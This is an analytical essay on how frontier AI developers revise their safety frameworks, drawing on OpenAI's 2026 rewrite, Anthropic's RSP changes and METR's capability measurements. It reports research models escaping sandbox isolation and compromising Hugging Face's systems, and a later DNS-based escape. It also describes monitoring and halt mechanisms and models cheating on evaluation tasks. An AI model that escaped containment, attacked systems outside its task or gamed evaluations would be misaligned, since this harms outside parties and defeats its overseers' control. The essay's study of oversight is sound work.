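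OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented these changes as a sharper focus with stronger requirements. That description fits the changes that tightened the framework, such as requiring a Safeguards Report that links each route to harm with specific protections and evidence that they work. It fits the shorter list of risks less well, because that change loosened the framework. The change in the release rule is mostly a clarification, because under the beta OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if safeguards brought the rating down to medium.

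Some of OpenAI's new material came from competitors. In footnotes, OpenAI credited Meta's framework with informing the five criteria and noted that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy. Revisions can therefore help frameworks converge by giving developers a chance to adopt what others have tried.

OpenAI made these changes before it needed them. In April 2025 it judged that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Two months later it announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and in February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

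The rules for Critical models were unfinished, however. For all three tracked categories, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework does not include that standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

### The breach at Hugging Face

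In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them during an internal cybersecurity test. They compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full abilities, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

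OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. It focused its monitoring on frontier training runs and on models its staff were using, which it considered the riskiest work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The framework had a similar gap. Version 2 warned that a model able to bypass OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. But for models with High cyber capability, it required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) only when OpenAI deployed those models on a large scale inside the company. The main model in the breach was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which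 OpenAI had rated High, not Critical. The failure therefore happened at an earlier stage of development, and probably at a lower level of capability, than the framework's strictest rules covered.

The breach is good evidence that the framework needed revising, though not that its thresholds were wrong. OpenAI later tested the production safeguards it had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. If so, OpenAI already had adequate protections but had not applied them to research models.

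### Astra and the Critical threshold

The second cause of the rewrite was Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release and that had no part in the breach. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown security flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

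OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed "a broader approach" extending beyond its current framework. It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned training run remained on hold.

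OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

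OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The sequence of events partly supports this. OpenAI restricted internet access for research models immediately after the breach, before it had the evidence about Astra. It began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools only after 7 August, because of the threshold. But the breach exposed the weakness in research environments, and much of the August announcement was about fixing that weakness.

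OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

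In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the July breach, which gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The test is relevant evidence because it simulates the failure that had happened, but it doesn't cover other ways of escaping.

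The threshold worked well as a warning. OpenAI had written it sixteen months earlier, and when a model came close to it, the company slowed down, told the public and strengthened its safeguards. The framework was much less useful for deciding what to do next. Taken literally, it called for OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI instead paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements. It could reply that those requirements were the missing standard, and that in early August it had not yet established that Astra was Critical. Outsiders cannot check this against the framework, because OpenAI designated a Critical model without first publishing the update it had expected to make.

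It is also somewhat unclear who would write that update. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and The Next Web repeated this as fact in its article on the update. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. The Next Web also reported that outside organisations would be involved in the update.

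### New rules outside the framework

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September another research model gained internet access, this time by exploiting a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that during the incident, an agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

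The monitoring introduced after July had therefore worked, but the isolation had failed again and the response had been slow. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines, and said it was working on a framework to codify them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November with a more complete set of rules. It divides a model's life into three stages (research, use by employees and release to the public), with a safety review before each move to the next. In the research stage, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without a live internet connection and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

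The rules also deal with the slow response in September. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too.

Once OpenAI's employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The model is then much less isolated, and OpenAI relies more on its alignment, on classifiers that block dangerous requests and on monitoring. Before giving employees this access, OpenAI tests how well the model respects restrictions and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. It runs more tests before a public release, including tests by outsiders for the most capable models, and looks for misuse across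 accounts afterwards.

Version 2 mainly covered the point of release, so the November rules fill the gap that the breach exposed. They have also slowed OpenAI down. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company said it had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed longer to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework as of early December 2026. The April 2025 version was then 599 days old, and OpenAI was still using its levels. In November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and High in both biology and AI self-improvement. The compliance document that OpenAI (2026) published in May is also based on the Preparedness Framework.

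Leaving the old text in place matters most for self-improvement, where OpenAI's leading model is now one level below Critical. A model reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it can, for several months, produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. This acceleration is much larger than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, although the companies use different baselines. Under the framework, OpenAI must still halt development at that point until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI has described its response to a Critical cyber model in some detail, but a model that speeds up research this much could make it move too fast for humans to oversee, even if the model never attacks anything.

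### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its framework on 17 May 2024, 2.0 on 4 February 2025, 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The gaps were 263, 230 and 207 days, a much steadier pace than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

All four versions are based on Critical Capability Levels, Google DeepMind's name for capability thresholds. Version 1.0 set these levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company believed its models could not yet pose these dangers, and it published the framework before putting all of it into practice, which it aimed to do by early 2025.

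Version 2.0 recommended how strongly to protect model weights at each level and set out a procedure for deciding whether safeguards were good enough for deployment. It also addressed deceptive alignment, the risk that a model would deliberately undermine human control. Version 3.0 added a level for harmful manipulation, said more about models that might resist correction or shutdown, and extended the review of safeguards to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. OpenAI's version 2 already had a comparable rule for large internal deployments of models with High cyber capability.

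By version 3.1, Google DeepMind's framework also had a higher security level and a set of Tracked Capability Levels, which serve as a warning before a model reaches a critical level. A year earlier, OpenAI had instead removed the two levels below High from its framework. Both choices are reasonable. OpenAI had found its lower levels to be of little use, while Google DeepMind's can give the company more time to prepare, but only if it acts when a model reaches one.

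Adding to a stable structure makes a framework easier to follow from one version to the next. A reader can directly compare the cybersecurity levels in two versions of Google DeepMind's framework, whereas OpenAI's change from a risk scorecard to capability thresholds leaves much less to compare. But a developer that takes this approach may keep a structure that no longer suits its models. Google DeepMind has not had to make a change as large as those in Anthropic's version 3.0 or OpenAI's version 2. It is hard to tell whether its first design was better or whether the company has yet to reach a threshold that would test that design as severely.

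### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, as the deadline in the Seoul commitments arrived. Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of its framework the same month. An outside deadline can therefore prompt a framework or a revision even when no model has come near a threshold.

A deadline that a developer sets for itself seems to have less force. In February 2025 xAI published a draft and promised a revised version within three months, but it took about six, releasing its Risk Management Framework in August. The delay matters more for a draft than it would for a finished policy, because until August xAI had only a provisional statement of what it would do.

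A developer can keep a promise to review its framework without changing it. Microsoft, for instance, can hold its six-monthly discussions and leave its framework as it is. When a framework stays the same, the developer may have reviewed it and found it adequate, or nobody may have looked closely. Readers can tell which only if the developer publishes the result of its review.

### What prompted the revisions

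The dates show how several of the main revisions relate to thresholds and incidents.

| Revision | What was happening |
|---|---|
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | OpenAI was two months from announcing that its models were nearing High in biology |
| Anthropic version 2.2, May 2025 | Anthropic was about to activate ASL-3 |
| Google DeepMind version 3.1, April 2026 | The summer's breaches had not yet happened |
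| Anthropic version 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic had said two weeks earlier that ruling out its lower research threshold was becoming harder |
| OpenAI's rewrite, announced August 2026 | Hugging Face had suffered the breach, and Astra was possibly Critical |

Most of these revisions came before the developer had announced that a model had crossed the relevant threshold. Revisions are most useful then, because there is still time to build the safeguards. But that is also when a developer can most easily relax a requirement it is about to face, as Anthropic did in version 2.2 with its requirement on insiders. In version 2, OpenAI used the time well by preparing in detail for High models, but it postponed the harder question of Critical models.

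OpenAI's rewrite is the only one in the table that followed an incident. An incident gives better evidence than a forecast because it shows which safeguard failed and at what stage. OpenAI found out in July that it had to monitor research models, and in September that it had to be able to stop them faster. It learned both only after its models had reached systems they were not supposed to, one of which belonged to another company. Waiting for that kind of evidence would be unacceptable for the most serious dangers in these frameworks, such as a new biological weapon.

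An incident doesn't always lead a developer to revise its framework. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic found that its own models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests, as Axios reported. Anthropic disclosed this in late July, but in early December the latest version of its policy was still the one that took effect on 8 July. OpenAI, too, has so far made its changes outside the framework, so the number of versions doesn't reliably show how quickly a company's safety practices are changing.

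## The argument that frameworks must change as capabilities grow

Developers usually defend revising their frameworks by pointing to how fast their models improve. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Nobody can specify the important risks, or the safeguards against them, before the capabilities exist.
2. Tests and thresholds go out of date as models improve.
3. A developer that follows an outdated rule loses safety as well as money.
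4. Developers should therefore revise their frameworks often.

The argument for revision depends largely on the claim that outdated rules can reduce safety. If they only cost money, a careful developer could accept them to keep its word.

### Writing rules for capabilities that do not exist

Nuclear engineers can often use records of past failures to estimate how likely a component is to fail. The Frontier Model Forum points out that frontier AI developers have no such records, so they rely on expert judgement and mostly describe risks in words. Biological weapons and cyberattacks at least have precedents, but the Forum considers the dangers of autonomous AI entirely new, with no established way to assess them. It expects developers to add to and amend the risks they cover as they learn.

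The record partly supports this argument. Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely blank, and OpenAI had not published a standard for Critical models when it first designated a model as Critical. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks a list of required safeguards makes sense only when people understand fairly well what belongs on it. He considers this at least moderately true of the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic already uses, but much less true of safeguards for more capable models. Some of the main risks may not appear until models are highly advanced, which makes those risks hard to study now.

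Karnofsky also worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, and he now thinks they overestimated how much tests would reveal. They had imagined a recognisable line between safe and dangerous models. Anthropic instead found itself in a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show that the risk was either low or high. This would have been hard to discover without testing models close to the line.

Still, people have described several dangers long before any model posed them. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, for example, provided a useful warning about Astra without being revised. Safeguards are harder to foresee than dangers because they depend on how a developer builds and uses a model and on what attackers try.

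A developer can also specify in its framework what it will do while the right safeguards remain unknown, as OpenAI does by halting development of Critical models. A default like this doesn't go out of date when models improve. Not knowing which safeguards future models will need is therefore a good reason to leave room in a framework for later additions, but it doesn't justify continuing development before those safeguards are specified.

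### Tests with a short life

The evidence that tests go out of date is much stronger, and METR's own work is a good example. METR measures models by their time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of the tasks they can complete as the time those tasks take skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and times the successful attempts. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts that chance at 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

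METR published its first time-horizon estimates in March 2025 and had to overhaul the tasks behind them within a year. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could easily get credit without doing the work. The new set had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model METR had measured at that point, had a time horizon of 320 minutes.

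The new set of tasks was released on 29 January 2026. On 8 May, 99 days later, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The problem had been visible since February, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Once a model can do nearly all the tasks, the results can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

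Cotra's own forecast held up just as poorly. In mid-January, the median guess for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which already seemed much too conservative by early March. A developer that schedules its next review by forecasting when its tests will fail could easily make the same mistake.

Replacing tests is also becoming expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. This could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

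Developers use a model's failures on tests as evidence that it is below a safety framework's threshold, and they lose that evidence when models start passing. If the framework names a particular test, as the first version of Anthropic's policy did, the developer must either change the text or keep running a test that is no longer very informative.

Capability thresholds last longer than the tests used to check for them. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous no matter how many sets of biology questions earlier models have passed. Developers have mostly rewritten such thresholds for reasons other than growing capabilities, such as ambiguous wording or a change of mind about which abilities matter. The exception is thresholds defined by a test score, including some of xAI's and Magic's, which can become outdated when the test does.

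### How far models move between reviews

METR built harder tasks and published new results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that those of public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. The table applies the formula to three intervals between reviews. For comparison, it includes two doubling times METR published in January 2026: 196 days for the period since 2019, and 89 days for models released since 2024.

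| Interval | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (Microsoft's discussions of its framework) | 1.9-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 12 months (OpenAI's promised review) | 3.6-fold | 10-fold | 17-fold |
| 16 months (OpenAI's April 2025 framework to its August 2026 announcement) | 5.6-fold | 22-fold | 45-fold |

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Small errors in the doubling time compound, so an error of 10% in the 3.6-month figure would put annual growth somewhere between 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one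 person's time and another's would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the trend. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates covered slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

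The formula can also roughly estimate how long a set of tests will stay useful. METR's January tasks became unreliable above 16 hours, and the best model then had a horizon of 5.3 hours, so the tests had room for about a threefold improvement. At 3.6 months per doubling, they should have lasted 3.6 × log₂3, or 5.7 months, but they lasted only a little over three. A developer that reviewed such tests only once a year could spend most of the year relying on results that were no longer informative.

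### Why task length is not a measure of risk

These figures don't show that models became 22 times as capable, let alone 22 times as dangerous, in the 16 months after OpenAI published its framework, because equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that difficulty for AI systems barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

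Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every measure of AI ability. No AI benchmark has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same rise in temperature. A higher score is some evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better. Even a low success rate could be transformative for some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, and for some attacks, where an attacker who can keep trying may need to succeed only once. A horizon based on 50% success would miss that danger.

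METR's tasks also cover only some of the relevant abilities. They are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are relevant to automated research and cyberattacks but provide very little evidence about biological weapons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, but the time horizons themselves differed greatly. The research group Epoch AI also urges caution about generalising. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can therefore train models more effectively.

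Models do less well where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the results useful. Even so, the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

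Some evidence from real work suggests a much larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their companies. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. The two numbers partly measure different things, because staff give models messier tasks than METR does, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. But using the longer figure to predict when a model could run a research project alone would probably give too early a date.

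Finally, risk depends on what surrounds the model. The breach at Hugging Face happened partly because OpenAI had left a research model without its production safeguards.

Time horizons can therefore help us estimate roughly how outdated tests could become, since they show that a great deal can change in a year, at least in software. But we can't use them to set a date for the next review, because a model could cross a threshold for biological weapons after a small improvement, or stay below it while its software horizon grows tenfold.

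### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Karnofsky gives the most detailed evidence that a fixed rule can harm safety. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy and began pushing for the rewrite a month later. He says fixed requirements helped the company when its staff could meet them and did harm when they could not.

Anthropic's safety policy helped it make its models hard to jailbreak. Besides good classifiers, this required engineers to build the classifiers into products and keep them cheap to run, other staff to handle complaints when the classifiers blocked harmless requests, and the partners that offered Anthropic's models to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities, but because the policy had made the goal official, the officer in charge of the policy could get them to work together. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic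 would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

The effect on security was more mixed. ASL-3 led Anthropic to expand its security work and limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a file as large as a model's weights. But staff disagreed about whether the standard required protection against sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks such protection was unrealistic in the time available, but that if the standard didn't require it, Anthropic could probably have complied without the new limits. He worries that Anthropic's focus on the weights led it to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

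The next level, ASL-4, caused more serious problems. Staff generally understood it to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would need this within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do it in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Teams could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't apply too soon, but they no longer had the urgency that had helped with ASL-3.

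The requirement also gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models. If it declared that a model had crossed the line, it would have to slow down or stop, and Karnofsky expected little public benefit from this because the evidence would not convince anyone else. He describes enormous pressure, which he felt himself, to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think it led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

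Karnofsky concludes that a public safety goal should be ambitious (more than the company would otherwise do), achievable in the time available, and robustly beneficial (still worth the effort if circumstances change). He compares this to running, where trying to beat a personal record produces a better time than trying to beat the world record. Protection against jailbreaks turned out to be ambitious and achievable, but Anthropic had derived its ASL-4 goals from what would make the risk low, without asking whether it could meet them.

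Karnofsky is an interested party, since he works for Anthropic and led the change he is defending, which freed the company from a potentially very expensive obligation. Outsiders can't check his description of the pressure inside the company. But he is criticising an approach he helped to design, and his admission that staff had a strong incentive to understate danger reflects badly on Anthropic. His account deserves some weight, though more as a description of how such rules can go wrong than as proof that loosening this one was right.

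Even if he is right about all of it, the ASL-4 requirement was not outdated, because the threat from states remained. Guarding against that threat had become too expensive for one company alone. Dropping the requirement removed the distortion without reducing the threat.

Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure on its assessments by having outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. It would still have had to bear the consequences of an unwelcome answer, but it would no longer have controlled the answer. Karnofsky wants outside review to become regular, but he considers it experimental and worries about finding reviewers who are both qualified and impartial.

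Karnofsky's test for goals also has a gap. If no achievable safeguard would make a model safe enough, a list of achievable goals doesn't help the developer decide whether to continue. Karnofsky relies on Anthropic's Risk Reports to disclose the danger in that situation. He thinks a pause might sometimes be right, but he doesn't trust anyone to define in advance when it would be.

Two less dramatic cases support the premise better. Anthropic's original three-month testing schedule took up time that its teams could have spent improving the tests. OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards did not cover the research model that escaped in July 2026, so the company could have followed the rule perfectly and still had the breach. In both cases, the developer could write a better rule without accepting more risk.

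### Changing the tests without changing the limits

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of threshold. One marks the point at which a model could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. The other limits the risk that may remain once safeguards are in place. Developers also need tests to measure a model against these thresholds. The argument that frameworks must change because AI is progressing fast applies very differently to these three parts.

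The argument is strongest for tests, which can become too easy for new models within months. Safeguards also need regular attention, since attackers find new ways around them. A capability threshold needs to change when its wording proves unclear or when someone finds a new route to serious harm. But faster progress gives almost no reason to change how much harm is acceptable, because the same deaths and damage are no more tolerable when models are more capable. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites as a comparison, classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

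A developer that wants to accept more risk therefore needs a different argument, such as the one Anthropic made for version 3.0 about less careful competitors. That argument may be right, but it depends on what competitors and governments do, and a developer could make it even if its tests still worked perfectly.

The separation between limits and tests isn't perfect in practice. A limit has little force if nobody can measure whether a model exceeds it, and a developer can weaken a limit without changing its wording by choosing a test that is easier to pass. When Anthropic replaced its sixfold safety buffer with informal estimates in 2024, it changed a testing rule but also made the required margin harder for outsiders to check. Frequent changes to tests are safest when the developer shows that each new test detects the danger at least as well as the old one.

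Frequent revision also takes people's time away from other safety work. Karnofsky's rewrite took about a year, and he describes the process as laborious. Even when the tests exist, METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to measure a single model, partly because people have to check runs in which the model may have cheated. Karnofsky wants revisions to involve some friction, though less than his did. He would also like readers to judge each change on its merits instead of presuming that any loosening is bad, but that would require them to place considerable trust in the developer's reasons.

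Another danger is that a developer will revise its rules mainly in response to the latest incident. The rules OpenAI published in November 2026 deal largely with what went wrong in July and September. OpenAI was right to fix those failures, but a company that learns mostly from incidents will learn most about dangers that cause small accidents before large ones. A model could give someone crucial help with a biological weapon without any earlier accident that the developer would notice. Regular reviews are useful because they make developers look again at risks like this one, even if they then leave the text unchanged.

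## Whether a framework its author can rewrite still binds

Anthropic's promise to hold back dangerous models barely constrained it in 2023, when none of its models came close to the thresholds in its policy. Such a promise seriously constrains a developer only when a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, which is also when the developer most wants to change it. A developer that can rewrite the promise without anyone else's approval may therefore drop it just when outsiders need it.

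This argument against easy revision assumes that other people act on the promise before the developer has to keep it, and that the developer loses too little by changing it.

### Time inconsistency

Governments face the same difficulty, which economists call time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that picks the best policy at each moment can end up with a worse result than one that follows a fixed rule. One of its examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. To discourage building, the government can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them is the best policy. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the defences.

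The government's best choice in this example changes because other people have already acted. Its goals stay the same throughout, and it is neither foolish nor dishonest. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* explains that policymakers are not playing a "game against nature", because people respond to what they expect a government to do. The Nobel Prize (2018) website's account of the work applies the idea to tax rates and monetary policy.

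A safety framework can fail in the same way. When a developer promises to hold back dangerous models, researchers may take jobs there, governments may put off stricter rules, and competitors may make similar promises. By the time a dangerous model exists, they have already made these decisions, so keeping the promise benefits the developer less than making it did. Even a well-meaning developer can then conclude that it should release the model.

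In the flood plain example, however, the government knows from the start that its rule is a good one. A developer may find out later that it promised the wrong thing, which is Karnofsky's main objection to rigid commitments. Time inconsistency is a reason to be bound by a good rule, but it doesn't help a developer find one.

A developer has an incentive to keep a promise when it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Suppose it would lose 10 points' worth of business by keeping the promise and 15 points' worth of trust by openly breaking it. It would then keep the promise, but if it could quietly revise the promise and lose only 3 points, it would do that instead and end up 7 points better off.

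Suppose a firm would gain 10 from a quiet revision and lose 15 if outsiders noticed the change and understood it. If the chance of that is one in five, the expected loss is only 3 (15 × 0.2), so the firm would revise. It would keep its promise only if the chance were above two in three (10 ÷ 15). Clear changelogs and attentive readers raise that chance, so they can make a promise more binding even if the firm keeps its right to revise.

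Publicity can't hold a developer to a promise if keeping it would hurt the developer more than the criticism for breaking it. Anthropic made its change openly in version 3.0 of its framework, and the press covered it critically. The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". The company went ahead anyway because keeping the promise could have meant pausing for years.

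A commenter on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the post defending the rewrite, compared the change to a nuclear power's decision not to retaliate after a first strike. Retaliating does no good by then, but the threat was meant to prevent the strike. The commenter argued that a credible promise to pause might likewise have prevented the race that now makes pausing look pointless, but wasn't sure it would have.

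The comparison is imperfect because retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a pause at Anthropic would help any competitor that just wants to get ahead. Karnofsky expects a pause would galvanise other developers and probably help them raise money and recruit. A credible promise could still reassure a competitor that would like to slow down but fears others would take advantage. Its value depends on whether such competitors exist, and Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about that.

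### Duties that depend on competitors

A developer can avoid some rewriting by stating in advance how its duties depend on what competitors do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written such clauses, but they start from opposite positions. The table also includes the escape clause in version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full.

| | Anthropic, version 2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3 |
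|---|---|---|---|
| Duty when the developer knows little about competitors | Required safeguards | Required safeguards | Its own company plan, with no duty to delay |
| What changes the duty | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A competitor develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk |
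| Effect | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Anthropic must delay until it meets a stricter standard |

Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements only if it can "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has acted in this way. It must also judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". It promises to share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

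These conditions are fairly demanding, since a rumour about a competitor's next model would not satisfy them. Anthropic's older clause was easier to invoke because the competitor only had to be "about to pass" a threshold. If Anthropic had invoked it, the company would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

OpenAI's clause is weak because it compares OpenAI with a careless competitor. If the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition.

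OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require a separate public acknowledgement if this leads the group to accept weaker safeguards.

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), added in version 3.0, describes three scenarios. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

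The second scenario requires "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of its own. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can. In the third scenario, a single competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily have to delay.

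The most likely situation is a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive, and Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case. Evidence about every competitor is hard to get. If Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting it for each of four competitors, it would have only a 41% chance of getting it for all four (0.8⁴). Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it often won't know enough to tell whether a scenario applies.

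OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards if it can't confirm that a competitor has been careless, whereas Anthropic may continue if it can't confirm that its competitors have been careful. If every developer adopted Anthropic's framework, they could all wait for evidence of one another's caution, and none would have to slow down first.

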